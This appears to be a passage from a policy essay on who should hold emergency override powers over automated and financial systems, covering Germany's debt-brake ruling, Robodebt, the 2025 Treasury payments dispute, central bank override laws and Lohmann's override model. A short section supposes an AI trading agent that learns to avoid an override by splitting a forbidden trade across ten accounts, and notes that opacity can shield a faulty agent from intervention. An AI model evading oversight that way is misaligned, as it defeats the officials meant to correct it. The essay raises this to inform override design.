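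Germany has its own, stricter limit, which a court enforces. The "debt brake" in its constitution restricts the federal government's borrowing to 0.35% of national output in normal times, about €12 billion in 2021. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency that the government can't control and that seriously harms the state's finances. Lifting it requires a majority of all members and a plan to repay the debt.

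The Bundestag used the exception in 2020, 2021 and 2022. For 2021 it had planned to borrow about €180 billion, and in April it added €60 billion to deal with the pandemic. The government had not needed the extra money by the end of the year.

A new coalition then moved the unused €60 billion of borrowing authority to a fund for climate projects. The law took effect in February 2022 but was backdated to the start of 2021. If the fund borrowed €15 billion in 2024 to subsidise heat pumps, the government would count the debt against 2021, when the limit was suspended, and could still borrow its full normal amount in 2024.

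The government justified this by arguing that the pandemic had weakened investment and that reliable funding for climate and digital projects would help the economy recover. Firms do plan over several years, and few will build a factory that depends on a subsidy that may lapse in December. But 197 members of the opposition CDU/CSU challenged the law, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void. The court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

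#### The link to the emergency

The court left parliament wide discretion over how to respond to an emergency and did not ask whether the borrowing was proportionate. But parliament had to show a plausible connection between the pandemic and what the money would pay for. The court held that parliament's discretion shrinks the longer an emergency lasts, and that parliament must give more detailed reasons each time it borrows again.

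The pandemic was almost two years old when the Bundestag debated the transfer. The government had not explained why the €60 billion was still unspent or what an earlier transfer to the same fund had achieved. The fund and its programmes were also much older than the pandemic.

#### One emergency for each year

The Bundestag must declare an emergency separately for each budget year and may use the emergency borrowing only for that year's measures. Storing the borrowing authority in a fund would have let the government borrow for years under an expired declaration. The court added that this was unnecessary because the Bundestag could declare a new emergency in any later year that met the conditions.

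#### A budget passed too late

The Bundestag passed the law after the budget year had ended. A budget is a plan, and by February 2022 it was too late to plan for 2021. The headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) state that parliament must adopt a supplementary budget by the end of the year it covers.

The climate fund lost about two-thirds of its money, and the government froze parts of its budget, according to the law publisher Conventus Law. Subsidies for modernising buildings and for electric vehicles were among those in doubt. A year earlier the court had refused to restrict use of the money while the case was pending, so by the time it ruled, 21 months after the law passed, companies and households had made plans that relied on the money.

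Delay is the main weakness of court review. Its strength is the sliding standard of proof, which EU rules lack. To extend a national escape clause, an EU country must show that the exceptional circumstances persist, but it doesn't have to explain what the earlier spending achieved.

Germany has since changed the limit itself. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending from the debt brake and allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Changing the limit took a two-thirds majority in both houses, which is much harder to get than an emergency declaration, but such a change suits needs that will last for decades.

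### Robodebt and the people who did not stop it

Payment software can affect people more directly than a budget limit does, because it can bill them. From 2015, an Australian programme that became known as Robodebt used software to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services devised the programme and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure. It covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward.

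#### Why averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the department demanded money unless the person could prove the figure wrong, often with payslips several years old.

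Suppose a student receives benefits for half the year and earns nothing, then works for the other half at $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. The student has earned $26,000 and owes nothing. The software averages the income to $1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, it calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, a total debt of $5,850.

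Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially vulnerable to errors because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

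Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over $750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about $2,000 each. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth $1.2 billion. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

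#### Who could have halted it

Several groups knew enough to act. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised before the launch that averaging did not comply with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved said no new legislation was needed. The commission heard that officials later ignored other serious warnings. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* said they had dismissed concerns for almost five years. Their political opponents made that statement, but it is supported by the fact that the scheme continued until late 2019.

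A tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that neither these decisions nor several official inquiries stopped the scheme. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, and the software kept issuing others. The rulings were also private, and the department didn't appeal, which kept the question from a higher court whose ruling would have bound the department in every case.

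The department had little reason to stop the scheme, because the government had already budgeted the expected recoveries as savings and stopping would have meant admitting that earlier debts were unlawful. That changed only with a Federal Court case, which the government conceded in November 2019 after its senior lawyer advised that it would lose.

Pausing the scheme early would have cost very little. The government collected roughly $43 million every three months on average. If all of it was owed, delaying that income by three months would have cost about $430,000 in interest, at 4% a year. If the debts were false, the pause would have spared people $43 million in wrongful demands. On those figures, a pause was worthwhile if there was even a 1% chance that the method was wrong, and judging by the tribunal's rulings alone, the chance was far higher.

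A trigger could have suspended the method without a decision by the department. For example, if a tribunal had rejected the same method in ten cases, the agency would have had to stop using it to issue new debts until a court ruled on it. People who had been overpaid would still have owed the money.

### The 2025 dispute over the US Treasury's payment system

Misuse of a power to stop payments can harm people who depend on the money. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, sends nearly nine in ten federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. Another agency, such as the Social Security Administration, certifies that it owes the money, and the bureau then pays it. Anyone who could change the bureau's systems could block payments by any of those agencies without their consent.

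In January 2025 members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump had set up under Elon Musk, sought access to the Treasury's payment systems. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted and then left. According to emails reported by the *New York Times*, he had argued that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had certified.

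The government said the team wanted to find fraud and waste, and that its members were Treasury employees with permission to read the data but not change it. It also said their work would not delay Social Security or Medicare payments. Waste was a real problem, and Congress's auditors estimated that agencies had made about $162 billion of improper payments in the 2024 budget year, though that figure includes payments with missing paperwork.

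Court filings complicated this account by showing that on 5 February the bureau had mistakenly given one member of the team permission to change records in a payment system. Staff found the error the next day, and the Treasury said its checks had found no unauthorised changes. The bureau had also begun to flag foreign-aid payments so that the State Department could decide whether they should go out. The government responded that the State Department made that decision and the Treasury only passed on the information.

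Unions and retirees sued in Washington, and 19 states sued in New York.

| Date in 2025 | Judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, Washington | With the government's agreement, limited the team's access to two people, who could only read records |
| 8 February | Paul Engelmayer, New York | Temporarily barred political appointees and staff from outside the Treasury from systems holding personal data |
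| 21 February | Jeannette Vargas, New York | Barred the team from those systems while the case continued |
| 7 March | Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, Washington | Refused the wider ban that the unions and retirees wanted |
| April and May | Jeannette Vargas, New York | Allowed team members access after training and vetting |

The government objected that the order of 8 February could be read as excluding even the Treasury Secretary, and Vargas clarified three days later that it did not exclude him. In her own ruling, she found that the Treasury had probably broken the law by rushing to grant access without properly weighing the risk to people's bank details and other private data.

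Her reasoning explains why the team could return after training. The orders protected data but did not settle whether the Treasury may withhold a payment that another agency has lawfully approved. Congress decides what the federal government spends, and a 1974 law restricts the president's power to withhold that money. Someone who controls the payment system could in practice get around that law long before a court ruled on a particular payment.

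In March 2025 the president ordered the Treasury to screen payments for fraud and error before releasing them. Checking for dead payees and false bank accounts is sensible, but the Treasury makes more than a billion payments a year, so a screen that wrongly stopped one in a thousand would delay over a million lawful payments.

Permissions to read payment records, delay a payment and cancel a payment should be separate. A delay could end automatically after a few days unless the agency that owes the money confirms that the payment is wrong.

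A faulty debt-collection system can stop, as Robodebt should have, but when a benefit system fails, the safest temporary measure is usually to repeat each person's last payment and correct it later. Suppose a million people receive $800 a fortnight and the right amount changes for 3% of them. Repeating the last payment gives 30,000 people the wrong amount, while stopping the system leaves all one million without money they may need for rent and food.

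## Who should hold the power

In the 2025 dispute over the US Treasury's payment system, the staff who could stop a payment had no clear right to decide whether the government owed it. In many automated systems, the people who can intervene similarly lack the authority to decide the outcome. For example, an exchange's night staff can halt a market in seconds but have no mandate to choose who loses money, and the finance minister who has that mandate may be unreachable at night.

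### Nine possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knows best | Conflict of interest | Can bear losses | Answers to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System operator | Seconds | Its own orders and prices | Earns fees from activity | Up to its own capital | Owners, regulator | Its own system |
| AI provider | Minutes | Its model | Sells the model | Rarely | Owners, customers | Every country it serves |
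| Market regulator | Minutes to hours | Firms' records across markets | May hide past supervisory mistakes | No | Legislature, courts | One country |
| Central bank | Hours | Payments and banks' cash | Has lent to the firms it judges | Yes, in its own currency | Legislature | Its currency |
| Finance minister | Hours to days | Public finances | Elections, own budget | Yes, through taxes | Voters, legislature | One country |
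| Legislature | Days to months | Voters' priorities | Elections, lobbying | Yes, through taxes | Voters | One country |
| Court | Days to years | Evidence the parties bring | Few | No | Higher courts | Its jurisdiction |
| Standing expert panel | Hours to days | Its own field | Members' past and future employers | No | Whoever appoints it | Usually one country |
| Automatic rule | Under a second | One or two numbers | Its author's | No | Nobody, except through its author | Wherever firms install it |

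No potential holder of override power can both act quickly and absorb large losses. An operator is the natural choice to order a short stop because it can also restart the system. But it may have a stake in the outcome, as critics said of the London Metal Exchange.

AI providers have the widest reach. When Anthropic obeyed a US order in June 2026, two models became unavailable worldwide, which no financial regulator could have achieved by itself. But a provider sees the requests sent to its model, not its customers' accounts. It might notice a thousand agents preparing to sell without knowing whether the sales are driven by panic or meant to protect against a loss. It should be able to withdraw a model it finds dangerous and should carry out lawful orders, but it is badly placed to decide whether a market needs rescuing.

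A market regulator can compare activity on several exchanges, but it has no money to lend. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs, but it cannot create foreign currency, so a British bank that runs short of dollars ultimately depends on the Federal Reserve. In 2008 and 2020 the Fed lent dollars to other central banks, which lent them to their own banks.

Courts can act quickly. A New York judge restricted access to the Treasury's payment systems within days, although Germany's constitutional court took 21 months to rule on the €60 billion transfer. Judges are good at stopping an official who has gone too far, but they can't act until someone sues, and they can't run a payment system.

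An expert panel faces few of the temptations a minister does, but a panel that can only advise is easy to ignore, as the European Fiscal Board found in 2022. An automatic rule removes those temptations while it runs, but nobody is there to notice when it does harm. Australia's electricity price cap automatically stayed in force in 2022 for that reason.

### When a government can overrule its central bank

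Central banking is a long-standing example of giving power to one body and letting another overrule it. Most rich countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank, because ministers may be tempted to cut them before an election. Some of those countries also let the government overrule the bank.

In Britain, *Part II Monetary Policy* of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury direct monetary policy by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. The Treasury must first consult the Bank's governor. While the order lasts, the Bank's legal duty to keep prices stable does not apply.

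Under the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister can issue a directive to the Bank with only Cabinet's approval and a disagreement that consultation has not resolved. The directive must be specific and state how long it lasts. This power, added in 1967, grew out of a public fight in 1961, when the government tried to remove the Bank's governor, James Coyne. He resigned after the Senate refused to dismiss him.

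The Parliament of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, as in force since March 2025, lets the government overrule one of the Reserve Bank's boards when they disagree about whether a policy best serves the Australian people. If talks fail, the board writes a statement of its views, and the government can then set the policy by an order of the Governor-General. The government must tell the board that it accepts responsibility for the policy.

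| | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Unresolved difference of opinion | Unresolved difference of opinion |
| Publication | Order goes before Parliament | Immediately in the official gazette, and before Parliament within 15 days | Order and both sides' statements go before Parliament within 15 sitting days |
| Parliament's approval | Both Houses within 28 days, or the order lapses | Not required | Not required |
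| Time limit | Three months | Whatever the directive states | None |
| Times used | Never | Never | Never |

Britain's limits are the strictest, but they have gaps. The 28-day limit excludes any break of more than four days by either House, so an order made at the start of a six-week summer break could run for 70 days before either House had to vote. The section does not prevent the Treasury from making a second order when the first expires.

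The British and Canadian clauses cover only monetary policy, so neither would let a minister stop a payment system. Australia's also covers the central bank's policies on payments and financial stability. The British Treasury has other powers, and *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a law journal article, counts four for directing the Bank of England, including a general power to give directions in the public interest. Separately, a 2012 law lets the Treasury direct the Bank in a financial crisis once the Bank has warned that public money may be at risk.

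#### Australia's argument about an unused power

In 2023 a review of Australia's central bank recommended abolishing the government's power to override the bank, partly because no government had ever used it. Most of the former governors who commented disagreed. AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* (2024) reported that one of them, Bernie Fraser, called the power a "safety valve" and said removing it might encourage other attacks on the bank's independence. The economist Steven Hamilton told a Senate committee that a power can matter even if nobody uses it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*.

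The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, offered the opposition a compromise that would have kept the override power but limited it to emergencies, AAP reported. He eventually made a deal with the Greens instead, and the law has no emergency limit. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* quoted the Greens' treasury spokesman, Nick McKim, who was relieved that the Treasurer had kept "the power to cut interest rates". McKim was describing an ordinary policy tool, a use that an emergency limit would rule out.

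An article reposted by Desi Australia (2025) says that governments have considered using the veto several times and that each time one side backed down or the two compromised. If so, the power has affected policy without appearing in any record. The article gives no details, so it's hard to say how often the bank gave way.

### Lohmann's model of a costly override

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* explains how a power can work without being used. It describes a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the option of removing the banker at a cost. Later work usually describes this option as overriding the banker's decision.

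In a simple version, the government wants to minimise this loss:

L = π² + λ(y − k)² + C (only if it overrides)

Here π is inflation, y is output compared with its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like output to be. The weight λ shows how much it cares about output, and C is the cost of an override. Output follows from:

y = π − πᵉ − z

Workers and firms set wages based on expected inflation, πᵉ, before they know the shock z. Inflation above πᵉ makes labour cheaper and raises output. The central banker has the same loss without C, but multiplies π² by 1 + ε, where ε is the banker's extra dislike of inflation.

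The banker is useful because people can predict the government's behaviour. Let λ = 1 and k = 2. A government that set policy itself would always be tempted to push inflation up a little. Wage-setters would expect this, so inflation would average 2% with no gain in output. With a banker whose ε is 2, inflation would average 0.67%, if nobody could override the banker. The drawback is that the banker does too little in a slump.

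#### How policy changes as shocks grow

The government's loss rises by (1 + λ) times the squared gap between actual inflation and the inflation it would choose. It overrides if that amount exceeds C. With λ = 1 and C = 2, it tolerates a gap of up to one percentage point. In the table, k is zero, which removes average inflation and leaves only the response to shocks.

| Fall in output from the shock | Inflation the government wants | Inflation the banker wants | What the banker does |
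|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

For shocks up to 4, the banker ignores the government. For larger shocks, the banker gives way just enough to avoid an override. If the shock is 8, the banker's preferred 2% would leave the government with a loss of 40. An override would cut that loss to 32 but add 2 of its own, for a total of 34, so the government would override. At 3%, the government's loss is also 34, so it has no reason to override.

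The government therefore never overrides, but the threat of an override raises inflation from 2.5% to 4% in the worst slump in the table. A count of overrides would miss this effect.

C, the cost to the government of overriding the central banker, has to be moderate. If it is zero, the government sets policy itself and the old inflation returns, but if it is enormous, the banker can ignore a depression. The three laws deliberately create much of this cost by requiring the government to act publicly and, in Australia, to accept responsibility.

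#### Why the right cost is hard to set

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, accept that Lohmann's arrangement beats both a fully independent banker and one who shares the public's preferences. But they think it implausible that a government could precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override. The arrangement also requires people to believe that the government would intervene in a crisis and stay out otherwise. Because "extreme economic circumstances" has no agreed definition, an opportunistic government can claim them in an ordinary downturn.

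One proposal is an independent committee, which needs no override. In the model, the committee has two members with overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, and others would like more of it after a shock. A new member of the second type may still vote for zero to gain a reputation for toughness that will be useful later. The immediate benefit of voting honestly grows with the square of the shock, so in a large enough shock it outweighs the value of the reputation. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in bad ones, without anyone having to define an emergency.

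This is a good argument for giving slow decisions to a standing panel. It depends on members who care about their reputations, so it wouldn't apply to a panel of AI models.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, found in theory that a central bank should have less independence where economic shocks vary more, because the economy needs more active help. If AI agents make markets less stable, the same reasoning supports easier overrides. Their evidence for the theory is weak, because the variability of shocks was not statistically significant when they tested four influences on independence in 19 countries.

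### When the overridden party is software

Lohmann's banker knows about the threat of an override and gives way to avoid it. A conventional trading program doesn't know about the threat, so after a shock of 8, a program with the banker's goals would stay at 2%, and the government would actually have to override it. In the model this leaves the government no worse off, because its loss is 34 either way. In practice somebody has to notice and act before the damage is done, and if they are late, the loss is 40. Officials would also have to use the power after every shock above 4, whereas with the banker they never need to use it.

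An AI agent that learns might respond to the threat of an override, but only if its training treats an override as a bad result. Even then, it would learn to avoid whatever triggers the override. The central banker in Lohmann's model can avoid an override only by moving towards the policy the government wants, but an agent could avoid one by splitting a forbidden trade among ten accounts, which brings the government no closer to what it wants.

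The government in Lohmann's model can also see the shock and judge the banker's response. Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, studied what happens when it can't. If the central bank tightens policy, the government may not know whether the bank is being too strict or responding to something it has seen in the money market. Overriding the bank might make things worse, so the government hesitates. In her numerical example, the range in which the central bank can set money growth without being overridden is 2 units wide if the government has full information and about 5 units wide if it has no information about the shock.

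Geraats argues that secrecy can help by protecting a sound central bank from political pressure. Opacity also protects an AI agent, whether it is sound or faulty, because an official who can't tell whether an odd trade reflects a fault or better information will tend to wait. Agents should therefore record the information they act on in a form that officials can read quickly.

The government in Lohmann's model also chooses the cost of an override, but the cost of stopping software depends on how many businesses rely on it. If banks retire their old systems and C rises from 2 to 8, the government tolerates a gap of two percentage points, and the banker can ignore the government for any shock up to 8. The software would gain this extra independence without anyone voting for it.

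The threat of an override can still influence the firm that owns the software, because its managers care about fines and lost business. A regulator that charges firms for each justified override gives them a reason to build programs that need fewer. This works best when one firm's program is at fault. It does little when 40 firms' agents all sell at once, because no single firm can prevent the override by changing its own agent.

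### Tucker's tests for unelected bodies

Lohmann's model shows how a government can control a body to which it has given power. It doesn't show which powers a democracy should give away. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, proposed tests for that in a 2018 book. In outline, legislators should give a power to an independent agency only if:

- they can state a goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it
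- the public's views about the goal are fairly settled
- elected politicians would find it hard to stick to the goal themselves
- the agency's tools are likely to work, and outside experts can check its judgment
- the agency won't have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values
- the legislature is able to supervise the agency.

Tucker also wants the law to settle in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis. He thinks elected politicians, not the agency, should decide whether to extend those powers.

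A short trading halt passes these tests easily, as does lending at a published rate against good collateral. The Texas commission's order to price electricity at $9,000 does much worse, because it came from appointed officials and shifted billions of dollars between companies. Cancelling the nickel trades also fails, because the whole effect was to decide who would lose.

#### Objections to the tests

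Almost every power affects someone's wealth. Higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers, and a 15-minute trading halt hurts a fund that needed to sell. Tucker's test excludes only major choices, so it depends on what counts as major. A law could set the threshold as an amount of money, for example by sending any decision expected to shift more than £100 million to someone with an elected mandate. Officials would then have to estimate the transfer before they acted, which is useful in itself.

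Mihov and Sibert repeat another objection, which the economist Bennett McCallum made to central bank contracts. If a government can't be trusted to keep its promises on inflation, it may not keep its promise to enforce the contract either. They accept that a government can sometimes commit itself to a broad arrangement, such as an independent central bank. A law is a better safeguard than a minister's word because repealing it is slow and public.

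Some critics oppose handing over such decisions at all. The Bank of England's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, a history of its legal goals, describes early complaints about giving responsibility to "unelected technocrats". The British override partly addresses this objection, since Parliament can have the final word for three months.

The most serious difficulty with the tests is speed. Tucker's advice to go back to elected politicians works when a crisis lasts for days, but a bank run among AI systems might be over before a minister could be briefed. It is also doubtful that the tools would work on AI agents, because no authority has yet stopped a whole class of trading agents in a live market. Until one has, legislators would do better to grant narrow, temporary powers and extend them as evidence accumulates.

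### Dividing the power among several bodies

One option is to split override authority so that each body holds only the part it handles well. Operators would pause a system for minutes, regulators would decide whether to extend the pause, and elected officials would approve anything that moves losses from one group to another.

| Action | Who decides | Limit | If the next body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
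| Pause | Operator or automatic rule | 15 minutes | The system restarts |
| Extend the pause | Regulator | End of the day | The system restarts with lower limits |
| Lend against good collateral | Central bank | An amount set in advance | Borrowers repay on the due date |
| Spend or risk public money | Finance minister | 28 days | The measure ends unless the legislature approves it |
| Cancel or reprice private trades | Independent official | Before trades settle | The trades stand |

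A minister is the right person to approve a loss that taxpayers may bear, because voters can remove the minister. But cancelling trades is better left to an independent official. In the nickel dispute, a British minister would have had political reasons to favour a London exchange over a US hedge fund.

Existing powers follow parts of this pattern. The Fed needs the Treasury Secretary's approval to lend to firms other than banks. In September 2022 the Bank of England chose which bonds to buy and when, and the Treasury agreed to cover the losses.

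Elected officials can give their approval before an emergency. A legislature could authorise the first £10 billion of secured loans in the annual budget and require a minister's signature only above that. Canada's central bank has broader freedom. If its governor believes that financial markets are under severe and unusual stress, the bank may buy almost any security from anyone. It must publish a notice of the governor's opinion, but only once the governor thinks the notice won't add much to the stress. The delay avoids setting off a panic, but it also lets the governor, who used the power, decide when the public finds out.

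### When the bodies disagree or delay

Each additional agency that must approve an override adds a way for a justified one to fail. If three agencies each have a 90% chance of agreeing in time during a real emergency, and they decide independently, all three agree only 73% of the time. The AI Kill Switch Act would have one department consult two others without needing their consent.

Shared responsibility can also leave nobody in charge. In 2007, the Bank of England, the Treasury and a separate regulator, the Financial Services Authority, shared oversight of Britain's banks. When news broke that the Bank was making an emergency loan to the lender Northern Rock, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The queues ended only after the finance minister guaranteed the deposits four days later, and MPs later criticised the lack of clear leadership. The guarantee put public money at risk, so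 an elected minister was the right person to give it, but someone should have prepared it beforehand.

Requiring both the operator and the regulator to approve an override can make each less careful. An operator who expects the regulator to catch mistakes may pause the system too readily, and a regulator who sees that the operator has already acted may assume it had good reason. If both rely on the same faulty data feed, the second approval adds delay but no protection.

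Whether an override should need a second body's approval depends on how much harm needless and missed overrides do. Suppose two bodies each approve 90% of justified overrides and 10% of needless ones, and they judge independently. If both must agree, they approve 81% of the justified ones and 1% of the needless ones. Requiring both therefore blocks nine more of every hundred needless overrides than one body would, but also nine more of every hundred justified ones. If half of all requests are justified, the second approval helps only when a needless override does more harm than a missed one.

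That condition rarely holds for a short pause, so the operator should be able to act alone. It often holds for actions that can't be undone, such as cancelling trades or paying out money without collateral, so a second body should agree first.

Many overrides fall between these, and the second body can review them afterwards. In Britain, an order overriding the central bank takes effect immediately but ends unless both Houses approve it. In the example, this would keep the 90% success rate, and needless overrides would last only until the review. The default matters because it applies when an agency can't decide. A pause should end if nobody extends it, but if the system has become dangerous, the fallback should be a limited service. Otherwise a regulator's indecision would put a faulty program back in full control.

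Someone also has to settle disputes. Australia's central bank has had three boards since March 2025, and by law the governor resolves any disagreement between them. A similar rule for a market emergency would name one official whose decision stands until a higher body changes it. That official has to be on the list before the emergency, along with a deputy to cover the hours when the official is asleep.

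Naming a single official is much harder when the system crosses borders. No one has authority over the whole currency market, and the British and American governments could give opposite orders about the same AI model. Regulators could at least agree that each may pause activity in its own country without the others' permission but must tell them at once. They could leave decisions about losses to the country whose taxpayers or courts would have to deal with those losses.

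## Misuse and the limits placed on it

Dividing override authority among several bodies limits what each can do alone, but any of them can still misuse its share. Misuse means using the power, or refusing to use it, for something other than its intended purpose. A false alarm raised in good faith isn't misuse, though it can look the same from outside and do as much harm.

Misuse takes six main forms: declaring a false emergency, favouring insiders, trading on advance knowledge of a stop, keeping the power too long, failing to act, and losing control of the override to an attacker.

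### A coal plant that could not close

A dispute in Michigan illustrates three of these, though the evidence for one is weaker. Consumers Energy, a private company, planned to close its ageing J.H. Campbell coal plant in 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator approved the plan after finding that other sources would more than replace the plant's output, at lower prices. Shortly before the closing date, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to keep running under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the department direct electricity supplies in an emergency.

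The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the Department of Energy's order to keep a Michigan coal plant running in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided on 11 September. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) reports that all three judges agreed the department had exceeded its authority. *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power* (Jones, 2026) explains that the record showed no genuine, imminent emergency. Inside Climate News reported that the government had argued it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. Had the judges accepted this argument, the department's own declaration of an emergency would have been enough to trigger its emergency powers.

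The court did not need to settle the allegation that the orders favoured insiders. Under the previous two administrations, the department used this power 12 times, each time at the request of a utility or grid operator, usually to let it exceed emissions limits briefly. Inside Climate News' *Unpacking Trump's Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal* describes the orders since May 2025 as seemingly meant to benefit coal producers. A sincere official might also want spare capacity while demand for electricity is rising, but that is an argument about long-term planning, which regulators had already considered.

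The department also kept the power by renewing its orders. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) asked it to reconsider its fifth order for the plant, issued on 19 May 2026 and running until 16 August. Every order had an end date, but the department could then issue another. By the time the judges struck down the first order, it had been out of force for about a year. Texas also held its electricity price at the maximum for too long in 2021, but for hours rather than months.

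### Advance knowledge, inaction and stolen controls

The best-known case of suspicious trading before an intervention involved a currency rather than a trading halt. On 15 August 2011 Kashya Hildebrand, whose husband Philipp chaired the Swiss National Bank, bought about 500,000 US dollars. Three weeks later the bank capped the value of the franc, and the dollar rose against it. Auditors found no breach of the bank's rules. Philipp Hildebrand said he had not known about the purchase beforehand, but he resigned in January 2012 because he could not prove it.

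Someone who learns five minutes early that an exchange will halt trading in a falling market can sell before everyone else has to wait. This is possible when officials decide on the halt, or when the exchange draws the threshold at random each day, since somebody has access to the number. A published threshold prevents it because every trader can see the halt coming.

Failing to act can do more damage than declaring a false emergency. The Federal Reserve, which Congress had created largely to stop banking panics, lent too little to prevent about 9,000 US banks from failing between 1930 and 1933. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, accepted the blame on its behalf in 2002. The Fed's inaction came mostly from mistaken ideas. Inaction becomes misuse when the holder of override authority gains from it, as Australia's welfare department did by leaving Robodebt running. Inaction is also hard to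 challenge in court because there is no order to contest.

Attackers can take over an override. Beanstalk, a blockchain protocol, had an emergency procedure that let holders of two-thirds of the votes approve a change as soon as the proposal was a day old. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in crypto-assets for a single transaction, used them to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, and approved a proposal that handed over the protocol's funds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. In December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by operating the breakers by hand.

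### Evidence from states of emergency

The largest counts of misuse come from national states of emergency, in which a government temporarily gains extra powers. *State of Emergency* (2024), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have done much of this work, reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 had one in force at the beginning of May 2020.

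In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government broke the constitution's rules in making it, ignored them while it lasted, or kept it in force beyond the permitted time. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more breaches than natural disasters did. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, breaches were more likely in a recession and where the constitution listed more reasons for declaring an emergency.

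Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This seems to count against rules that require two approvals. Part of the explanation may be that a government that needs two approvals has one more rule to break. Even so, the result suggests that officials can skip a second approval that is only a written rule. An automated system can make this harder by rejecting an override command until two people have entered separate credentials.

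*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that the pandemic reversed the usual pattern, with unlawful emergencies more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Democracies may have had more rules to break, and courts and journalists able to expose the breaches. Many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency, according to *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), so counts of declarations miss them.

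Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. At that rate, a 4% annual risk would rise to 7%. But the troubles that lead a government to declare an emergency can also weaken its democracy, so the declaration may account for only part of the increase.

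Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They found that more people died, for a given number affected, where constitutions gave governments more emergency powers. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, so use of the powers can't be the whole explanation. Something else about those countries may account for some of it.

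These studies don't cover exchanges or payment systems, and someone who can halt trading for 15 minutes has far less to gain from misuse than someone who can rule by decree for a year. The studies therefore can't show how often market overrides are misused. Their most useful finding for designers is that misuse was more common where the law allowed more reasons for declaring an emergency.

### The tariff ruling

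A court can enforce the scope of an emergency power without deciding whether the emergency is real. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad with measures that include blocking or regulating imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%.

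On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the majority held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The act lists nine things the president may do, and none of them raises revenue.

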